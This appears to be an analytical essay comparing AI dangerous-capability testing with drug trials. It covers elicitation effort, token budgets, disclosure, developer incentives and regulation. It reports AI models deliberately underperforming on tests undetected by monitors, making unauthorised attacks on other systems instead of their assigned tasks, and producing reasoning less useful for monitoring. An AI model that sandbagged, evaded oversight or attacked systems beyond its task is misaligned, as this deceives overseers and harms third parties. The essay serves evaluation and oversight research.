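| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Below the first critical level | Its information was accurate and usable, but not complete or detailed enough at critical stages |
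| Muse Spark (Meta) | "High" risk without safeguards, "moderate or lower" with them | It did too well on the tests to rule out serious help |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | No level stated | It scored about the same as Grok 4 and other models |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta either conceded that their models had a dangerous ability or said they could not rule it out. They relied on safeguards and no longer claimed that the models were too weak to be dangerous. This counts against the suspicion that developers always report finding nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI still claimed that they found no dangerous ability at the next threshold up, where weak elicitation could mislead them just as it could at the lower one.

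xAI's comparison with other models is a poor argument for safety. If every developer shows only that its model is no worse than its competitors' latest, all of them can become dangerous together without any report raising an alarm. McCaslin and colleagues warn of this ratchet, although they accept such comparisons for models that are clearly behind the leaders.

Some of the gaps from 2025 had narrowed. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with 19 PhD experts on one test and 12 on another. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all described giving models tools, more computing time or repeated attempts. But the institute found that developers rarely set numerical thresholds, so outsiders often could not tell which results would trigger stronger safeguards.

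None of the nine companies reported a human uplift study for the model in question. Anthropic had run such studies for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and an outside laboratory had run one that included Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the nine companies reported an independent review of its tests.

Outside groups tested several of the models, but developers kept considerable control over what became public. OpenAI and Google had the final say over what their model reports included about these tests. Testers needed OpenAI's approval to publish their pre-release findings on GPT-5.5 separately. OpenAI told the institute that the outside tests of GPT-5.5 had finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company.

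Laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. The Illinois law adds a yearly outside audit from 2028. The audit will check whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, so a developer whose framework sets weak tests could still pass.

### Tests with safeguards switched on

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and may add filters that block answers. If these safeguards are active during a capability test, a refusal can look like a lack of knowledge. For example, a model that could correctly answer 80 of 100 dangerous questions but refuses 60 of those 80 would score 20%, even though a user who gets around the safeguards could get all 80 answers.

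*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test models both with and without safeguards. Testing without them measures what a model could do if the safeguards failed, and testing with them measures how well the safeguards work. The researchers tried this on four models that are now old. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. GPT-4o and o1 had similar chemistry scores, between 70% and 75%, so a knowledge test alone would not have shown that GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%.

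At that time, OpenAI had published results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had tested versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models that rarely refused, and Google had reported only tests with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, Meta and xAI reported using versions without the usual refusals for at least some tests. OpenAI gave outside researchers versions that refused less, and Google switched off safety filters for its outside testers.

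Removing a model's safeguards can lower its test scores, because the extra training that stops it from refusing can also make it less capable. McCaslin and colleagues note that o1 did better on two tests with its safeguards in place. A developer that wants to know the most a model can do should therefore test it with and without safeguards and use the higher score.

### Why developers withhold detail

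AI developers have a better case for withholding details of their tests than drug companies have for withholding data on side effects, because the details could endanger the public. A detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen could serve as instructions, which specialists call an information hazard. Publicity can also give people an idea they would not otherwise have had, which is called an attention hazard.

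The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* proposes three levels of disclosure for biological tests. The forum is an industry body for leading AI developers, so the proposal reflects what its member companies were willing to consider.

- **The public** would get the research question, general methods, main results and limitations, along with an example question in which the dangerous parts are blacked out.
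- **Trusted experts and government agencies** would also get full threat scenarios, detailed methods and details of elicitation.
- **Those directly responsible for safety**, such as the developer, would keep specific weaknesses in the model, training data and private test sets to themselves.

The forum recommends publishing an example question, which none of the three reports from spring 2025 did. But it puts details of elicitation on the second level, while acknowledging that many experts wanted them public. It suggests that a developer could at least publish how many hours its staff spent on elicitation.

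How much detail a developer should publish can also depend on the result. Some of the experts the forum consulted wanted more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks an ability, so that outsiders can check the claim. If the tests find a dangerous ability, the developer may have good reason to publish little more than the overall risk level. It makes sense to treat the two cases differently, because the details of a failed attempt to get dangerous help are usually less useful to an attacker than those of a successful one.

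Secrecy can also protect a developer's commercial interests or hide a weak test, and outsiders cannot tell why details were withheld. STREAM proposes that the developer show the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Readers would still not see the details, but they would not have to rely on the developer's account alone.

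### Anthropic's reports and its internal data

The most important evidence about whether a model can automate AI research may come from something other than a test. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic based its conclusion on the absence of a sustained doubling in the speed of progress and on a senior official's judgement that the model could not replace experienced researchers, rather than on the model's scores on research tasks. Outsiders can check such claims only if the company shows them internal data.

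METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed developers' reports with access to unpublished material. These reviews are the closest equivalent in AI to comparing a drug trial's journal article with its clinical study report. Their findings have varied. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR used an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. METR found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, though METR wanted more analysis in places.

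In May METR was more critical of another Anthropic report, from February, on the risk that Anthropic's models could automate AI research. METR judged in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR also doubted the survey evidence, because its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to survey questions like these. Much of Anthropic's evidence was not public, and METR did not examine whether the company was right to withhold it.

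Anthropic published its next risk report in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work was going twice as fast. The rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its models had outgrown its best task-based tests.

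In November METR published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. In a separate review, METR said the August report had understated the acceleration.

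The two estimates are not directly comparable. Anthropic compared the speed of its research with and without AI, while METR compared the models' recent improvement with their improvement in an earlier period. METR's estimate also describes October, whereas the August report covered events only up to 15 July, so some of the difference could reflect real change. METR's separate review of the August report is therefore stronger evidence that Anthropic understated the acceleration.

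Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That may be true, but without the evidence the public cannot easily check METR's reasoning and has to rely on its judgement.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI speeding up research, which is met if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met this threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so it did not concede that its current models had already crossed the threshold.

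An understated estimate does not show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. The August report also contained unflattering facts that outsiders would have struggled to discover. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi had expected mistakes at least this bad but had not expected Anthropic to choose to reveal them. He found the report mildly reassuring, provided Anthropic had not left out something worse.

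## Experiments on how testing effort changes what a model shows

A model's score depends partly on how hard its testers try. Researchers can measure this effect by giving one model the same tasks under different conditions, much as other researchers asked the same patients both open and direct questions about side effects. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published several such experiments in 2026, mainly on hacking.

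### How a failure becomes a success

Many hacking tests are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find a hidden piece of text on a target computer. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes most of the things its testers could try after a model fails one.

Testers could start with the prompt. A model asked only whether the computer is secure may reply with general advice, but it may start searching if the prompt states the goal and describes the flag. Testers could also let the model run commands, so that it can look at what is on the computer, read error messages and correct its mistakes instead of having to guess. They could fine-tune the model by training it further on similar challenges. If it refuses because the request looks criminal, they could use a version without safeguards or try to get around the safeguards.

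The model may also run out of budget while it is on the right track. Testers usually set the budget in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. A larger budget lets the model finish, but a long task can exceed the text the model can take in at once. Testers can then use compaction, in which the model summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. Finally, they could let the model try again. A model that succeeds in 20% of attempts has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five.

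The effect of one change can depend on the others. Tools don't help a model that refuses the task, and a bigger budget may do little for a model that has no tools to check its work. A developer that tries one change at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them matters. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, so settings that worked for a developer's last model may not work for its next one.

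### The virology test that showed no progress

OpenAI's report on o3 included a test in which models work out what went wrong in virology experiments. The models had to choose the one correct answer from a list, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, recommends a harder format in which a model has to identify every correct answer. When SecureBio used that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, according to Reed and colleagues. Readers of OpenAI's report could have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

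Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached its ceiling. The harder format can also magnify a small difference. Suppose each question has five statements and a model must judge all five correctly. A model that judges 85% of statements correctly would get 44% of the questions right, and one that judges 81% correctly would get 35%, so a four-point gap becomes a nine-point gap.

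Chance may have played some part. SecureBio says the final test has 322 questions. If both models answered all of them, a nine-point gap would be unlikely to arise by chance (p is about 0.02), but a tie would still be compatible with a true gap of up to about eight points. OpenAI had used an early version with slightly different questions, which could also have affected the scores. There is no sign that OpenAI chose the easier format to hide anything, since SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out.

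### One model with two scores

The effect was much larger on ARC-AGI-3, a test of general reasoning made up of puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. In its standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI says it was puzzled by the low score of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had solved longstanding problems in mathematics. OpenAI switched on one setting that preserves the model's earlier reasoning and another that compacts long conversations, and the score tripled. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the standard setup.

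*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the test, gives a later model's scores on the standard and adapted setups. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that it needed the adapted setup to do so. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

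| Model and reasoning effort | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% result cost about $19,000, less than the roughly $26,000 spent on its 62.7% result. More reasoning did not always help, since the model did worse on the standard setup with low reasoning effort than with none.

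ARC Prize keeps the standard setup because it tests every company's models under the same conditions. That is sensible for ranking models, but a test for dangerous capabilities should show what a model can do for someone who uses all its features. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* similarly warns that testing a model with a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what it could do with a better one. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union.

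OpenAI had a good reason to investigate a disappointing score on a reasoning test, and its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% in the opening paragraph. A low score on a bioweapons test would give a developer less reason to check whether someone had left a setting off, though nobody seems to have measured how often developers investigate unexpected scores on each kind of test.

### Larger budgets in hacking tests

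Low token limits make tests cheaper but can lead testers to underestimate a model. To measure this effect, AISI and the testing company Irregular each gave models released up to November 2025 much larger budgets than usual on their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rates kept rising with the budget and that newer models gained more than older ones. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

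An attempt with AISI's full budget cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, a developer could run 71 such tasks five times each for about $3,550. Cost is therefore a weak excuse for giving a model a low budget on tasks of this size, although it rises quickly for harder tasks.

The token budget can also determine whether a model appears to cross a threshold. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates models' "time horizon" on hacking tasks, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model has an 80% chance of completing. For the most advanced models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. If a developer had promised stronger safeguards once its model could do a full day's hacking work, the model would reach that threshold only when tested with the larger budget.

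Tasks that take people longer also tend to need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the hardest tasks first. AISI found this pattern in its own hacking tasks and in METR's software tasks. One of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on such attacks by up to 59%, with no plateau observed.

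Results vary more in other subjects. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks outside hacking, with ten attempts at each task. The table shows the percentage points the models gained from a larger budget than usual and from submitting further answers within an attempt. The two gains overlap, so they cannot be added.

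| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Gain from larger budget | Gain from further answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
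| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. On HealthBench, a computing budget more than 600 times the usual one barely raised scores, so a low score on a small budget can be accurate. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

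None of these experiments tested help with biological weapons. A model can't run the laboratory experiment it is advising on, so the gains in hacking may not carry over to biology. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and did no further training, so a determined team could probably get more out of the same models. Their work doesn't show how much fine-tuning would add.

### What repeated failures can rule out

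If a model fails all 20 attempts at a dangerous task, its true success rate could be as high as about 14% per attempt, by the exact formula behind the rule of three. At that rate, a user who made 20 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. The developer would need about 300 failures in a row to bring the upper limit down to 1%. Even at 1%, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

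Expert red-teamers usually repeat tests far less often. AISI wrote in 2024 that its experts generally tested each scenario only once. A single failure is compatible with any success rate up to 95%. Experts also learn things from a conversation that a count of successes leaves out, such as how close the model came to succeeding.

Weak elicitation makes a run of failures more likely. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million. In 20 attempts, testers would have a 36% chance of seeing no successes with the smaller budget, but less than a 0.1% chance with the larger one.

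These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and that the user can tell which one worked. A hacker finds out at once whether an attempt worked, but someone with 20 different laboratory protocols would have to try them out. In experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, further answers on Humanity's Last Exam added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and only 9 when it did not. A model may also perform below its ability when tested, a problem with no close equivalent in drugs.

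### Eight days with GPT-5.5

SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. It ran automated tests, and three of its experts spent about 22 hours in total questioning the models. AISI estimated in 2024 that a light, automated assessment takes one to two weeks, including the report, and that the testing in the most thorough assessments, which can include a human uplift study, can take several weeks. A developer may also be in a hurry to release its model, but its staff can start testing during training and don't lose access after a week.

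GPT-5.5 answered all the questions on the virology test that had separated o3 from o1, scoring 52% in the harder format and beating every expert who had taken the test. But in a test of designing potentially dangerous proteins with specialised AI tools, it refused so often that SecureBio found it hard to draw conclusions. Its refusals also made it hard for two of the three experts to find the limits of its knowledge in their own fields.

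OpenAI had switched off the filter that blocks biological content, but the model still refused requests on its own. SecureBio says it asks developers for versions with neither the filter nor the safety training.

Testers can leave refusals out of a score instead of counting them as failures, but the score then covers only the questions the model answered. On a test about dangerous pathogens, the older Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 by this method, but it had refused more than 90% of the questions. Some refusals were also only partial. In one protein-design task, GPT-5.5 first refused in every run, but then often offered an "alternative" that met many of the original requirements.

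SecureBio reports that it did not systematically test whether users could get around GPT-5.5's safeguards. The assessment is strong evidence that the model has expert knowledge of virology, because a high score on the harder format is difficult to get by chance, but it is much weaker evidence about what the model cannot do.

### When elicitation overstates the danger

Testers who keep adjusting a prompt until the model does well on a set of questions may also end up with a prompt that works only on those questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests adjusting the settings on 70% to 80% of the questions and reporting the score on the rest. This split is hard to use with a short test. Anthropic's private bioweapons test has 33 questions, so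 only seven to ten would be left for the final score.

Generous scoring can have a similar effect. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 answers per attempt and counted a task as solved if any was right. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so the main score overstated the quality of their final advice.

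Even a fair score measures only how the model performs alone, while people using it may ask the wrong questions or fail at the practical work. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want developers to measure uplift instead, which is the ratio of people's performance with the model to their performance with ordinary tools. If 40% of novices complete a task using internet search and 44% complete it with the model, the ratio is 1.1, however well the model does by itself.

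They recommend 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, for example a fivefold improvement. After a null result, researchers should test whether any effect lies within limits set in advance, as in a non-inferiority trial. This would make a null result far more informative. But a fivefold improvement is a lenient limit for common tasks, because a model that raised novices' success from 10% to 40% would stay below it. The ratio also becomes infinite if nobody succeeds without the model, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability. But even if none of the 20 people in a comparison group succeeds, the true rate of unaided success could be as high as 14%.

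The realistic amount of elicitation depends on which attackers the developer is worried about. AISI suggests that testers concerned about inexperienced attackers should use prompts like those such attackers would write. A success that took expert prompting and 50 million tokens is weak evidence of what a novice could do today. But experts can share their prompts and software, and AISI points out that as tokens get cheaper, more people can afford large token budgets.

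## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Testers can miss a model's ability if they make only a weak attempt to elicit it, much as investigators in a drug trial can miss a side effect if they ask participants vague questions. In both fields, the organisation that pays for the work usually decides how much effort goes into it. The comparison is less exact in other respects.

| Feature | Drug trial | Dangerous capability test | Match |
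|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The sponsor | The developer, though outside groups also test some models | Close |
| Result wanted | No harm | Usually no dangerous ability, but ability also sells | Partial |
| Effect of weak effort | Staff miss events | Testers miss abilities | Close |
| Basis for comparison | A control group | A threshold, human experts or an older model | Poor |
| What the result describes | How often a harm occurs | The most a model can do | Poor |
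| Who sees the raw data | The sponsor and regulators | The developer and sometimes invited testers | Partial |
| Whether outsiders can repeat it | Hardly ever | Often, once the model is public | Poor |
| What follows a bad result | A regulator can refuse or withdraw the drug | The developer usually chooses the response | Poor |

### Tests without a control group

A drug trial needs a control group to show which harms the drug caused, because people on placebo also have headaches and heart attacks. Without a control group, a capability test can still show that a model broke into a test network, but not how much the model adds to what people could already do with ordinary tools. Human uplift studies measure that difference, but developers seldom run them.

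A control group also protects a trial against some careless recording, because missing the same share of events in both groups leaves the relative risk unchanged. A capability score compared with a fixed threshold lacks this protection. Suppose a developer's threshold is 60% of tasks, and its model could solve 70%. If testers draw out only six tenths of that ability, the model scores 42% and seems well below the threshold. Weak testing therefore biases the score downward, and repeating the same test doesn't remove the bias.

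Comparing the model with human experts doesn't solve this. The experts' scores depend on how much time they had and how hard they tried, while the model's depend on its prompts and tools, so there is no reason to expect the errors in the two scores to cancel out.

An older model tested under the same conditions is closer to a control. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests of three OpenAI models on the institute's hardest simulated company network, which has no deliberately planted way in. The two newer models broke in on every completed run, and the older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. A set-up error had given the models more initial access than AISI intended. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access, the error alone can't explain why the newer models succeeded.

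### What one success proves

In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. By the exact formula behind the rule of three, 12 successes in a row put the lower limit for the true success rate at about 78%, while 12 failures would have been compatible with a rate as high as 22%.

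A single success in a dangerous capability test shows that the model can do the task, whereas a single liver failure among patients on a drug shows very little, because it might have happened anyway. Drug trials measure how often a harm occurs in a population, and each patient faces roughly the average risk. Someone misusing a model can keep trying and needs to succeed only once, so the model's average score matters less.

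A side effect that affects 1% of patients may be acceptable in a useful drug, but a 1% success rate at breaking into company networks is a serious danger because attackers can keep trying. The average cost of a successful break-in is roughly the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168. If a weaker model cost the same per attempt but succeeded only 1% of the time, a break-in would cost about $16,800 on average, which many criminal groups could afford.

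A positive result is more convincing in a capability test than in a trial, but a null result is harder to establish, partly because a model might do badly on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that when staff pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without the monitors noticing. The result doesn't show whether the model would do this unprompted.

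### How far outsiders can repeat the work

Repeating a large drug trial takes years and can cost many millions of dollars. But anyone can pay to test a public AI model, so a developer that understates the model's abilities risks being corrected within days. This is an advantage over medicine, where researchers had to wait for lawsuits to see some of Merck's analyses.

The advantage is smallest for the most dangerous abilities. AISI switches off safeguards to find out the most a model can do, and after an incident in its cyber testing it wrote that the configurations it had used were not commercially available. A university team that gave the public version the same tasks might record mostly refusals, and it would also lack the private test sets. Unless the developer cooperates, outsiders can therefore check a claim about mathematics much more easily than one about bioweapons.

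Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, which makes independent testing easier. But if the tests go badly, the developer can't recall the model the way a company can recall a drug. In AISI's internal tests in 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models, and AISI later measured smaller gaps. AISI cautions that this pattern may not hold for the latest jumps in hacking ability. If it does hold, governments and companies will have only months after a dangerous ability is found in a closed model to prepare for an open one that has it.

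Findings about AI also go out of date faster. A drug's chemistry doesn't change, so a trial from 2000 can still inform a doctor today. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task the best models can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, that length grows almost sixfold in a year. A null result for one model is therefore weak evidence about its successor, even if the test was excellent.

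AI developers can at least correct their reports quickly. OpenAI (2026) amended GPT-6 Astra's model report 19 days after release, adding results from updated versions of its alignment tests. The journal that published Study 329 took 24 years to attach an expression of concern to the article.

### When a developer wants to look dangerous

A drug's sponsor gains nothing from finding that the drug damages the liver, but an AI developer can gain from finding that its model is good at hacking, because customers can use the same skill to find and repair flaws in their own software. *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay from the time of OpenAI's o1 model, argues that developers benefit from mildly frightening results and can amplify them by choosing which testers get access and what to feature in the model report.

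Developers have also tried to make their models look good on ordinary benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues cite companies that tested several versions of a model to fit a particular benchmark, or compared their model with competitors' outdated scores. A developer can have reason to push hard for a high score on an ordinary benchmark but not on a dangerous capability test, much as a sponsor measures benefits more carefully than harms.

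The clearest example of a developer publishing an alarming result is OpenAI's cyber rating of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, on 7 August 2026, that it could no longer rule out that the model, still in development, had reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI's policy requires stronger safeguards even during development. It had come to that conclusion the night before.

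OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-protected real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that measures how well models exploit known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. While working on these, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a protected browser and took full control of a protected operating system.

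This is strong evidence of ability, although it covers only a few pieces of software and OpenAI's definition refers to "many" systems. Results from Irregular, an outside company, were also somewhat less dramatic. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of easy challenges and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". OpenAI seems to have accepted the rating without waiting for overwhelming proof.

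AISI concluded in December that its results supported the Critical rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Constantin, AISI had spent five months building the test network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. The network had no staff defending it, so the test doesn't show that the models could beat an alert security team. But AISI has no product to sell, so its support makes it unlikely that the rating was just marketing.

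### What the rating cost OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating and less than four weeks after its first warning. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release, strengthened its safeguards, and limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. These were sacrifices, but OpenAI could still sell the model, which it called the most capable it had broadly deployed.

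The Frontier Model Forum describes its member companies as setting their own thresholds, judging whether a model has crossed them and deciding which safeguards are sufficient. A drug company whose trial found a serious harm could not decide for itself that a warning label made the drug safe enough to sell.

The essay on the politics of AI testing warned that people would learn to ignore alarming results if those results had no consequences. GPT-6 Astra's rating did have consequences, but a reader who sees a company call a model Critical and release it in the same week could still conclude that the word means little.

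A company's wish to impress probably outweighs its wish to release freely when the rating still allows a profitable release, customers want the ability for legitimate purposes, and outsiders are likely to discover it anyway. Hacking ability met all three conditions. A company would have much less reason to look hard for an ability that would force it to stop a release or that had few legitimate buyers. This is a prediction based on incentives, and one prominent rating isn't enough to show how often companies behave this way.

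Tests of a model's behaviour provide a contrast, because buyers don't want a model that breaks into systems without permission. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. In one OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026), published 25 days after the release, reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or the older GPT-5.5.

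Both results may be correct. OpenAI had based its test on a July incident in which its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and had since strengthened its training against such behaviour. A model can learn to behave well in one familiar situation and still misbehave in others. AISI used other AI models to simulate the whole environment and turned off the filters that normally block such attacks. Still, the developer's own test gave the more reassuring result, as critics of drug companies would expect. OpenAI did publish other unflattering findings, including that the model's written reasoning had become less useful for monitoring it.

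Once a developer concedes that a model is dangerous, it wants a null result from tests of the safeguards, meaning that nobody can get past them. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into helping with cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made 20 independent attempts against Astra and its refusals were the only obstacle, the chance of at least one success would be about 83%. OpenAI also uses filters and investigates suspicious accounts, so the real chance should be lower, but we can't tell how much lower from the refusal rate. Weak testing once made models look harmless, and it would also make these safeguards look better.

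### What the law requires

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company has to convince the FDA that the drug is safe and effective. The company submits individual patients' records, which the agency's statisticians can reanalyse, as they did with Merck's data on Vioxx. It must also post adverse events from many trials in a public registry. No general law requires AI developers to meet a comparable standard of proof before releasing a model.

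The European Union's rules for AI come closest to those for drug trials. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a detailed model report when they put a model on the market. They also agree to use state-of-the-art methods to elicit a model's capabilities, to guard against models that underperform on purpose, and in most cases to bring in independent evaluators.

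The code therefore requires more on elicitation than STREAM, which covers only how developers describe their tests. But signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, although the Act still applies to companies that don't sign. The public may get only a summary of the report. The AI Office can request more information, test a model itself and impose fines, but developers don't need its approval before releasing a model.

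California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments, and say how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

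The California law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That could deter a company from hiding a result it already has. But the law doesn't prescribe any particular test or level of effort, so a developer that tested half-heartedly could truthfully report that it found nothing. Developers may also redact their reports to protect trade secrets or public safety, though they must explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years.

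US federal policy is harder to assess. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In August, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House had announced its framework for evaluating these models but would not publish it. Outsiders therefore can't tell what developers have to show, or what results would concern the government.

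The framework may also be less voluntary than its name suggests. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. The US government can evidently stop a release, as the FDA can. But the FDA publishes its requirements and often its reviewers' reasoning, so readers of the VIGOR article could have learned about the three missing heart attacks in 2001. A secret review may protect the public from a dangerous model, but it doesn't help outsiders judge a developer's claims.

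### Volkswagen, tobacco and other precedents

McCaslin and colleagues cite Vioxx alongside four other cases in which companies misled the public about safety. The Volkswagen case is probably the closest to AI testing. The company fitted diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

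Unlike drug trials, emissions tests and capability tests both compare a product with a fixed limit instead of a control group, and outsiders can repeat them fairly cheaply. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered Volkswagen's excess emissions by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board. The cars also behaved differently when they were being tested, as an AI model might but a drug cannot.

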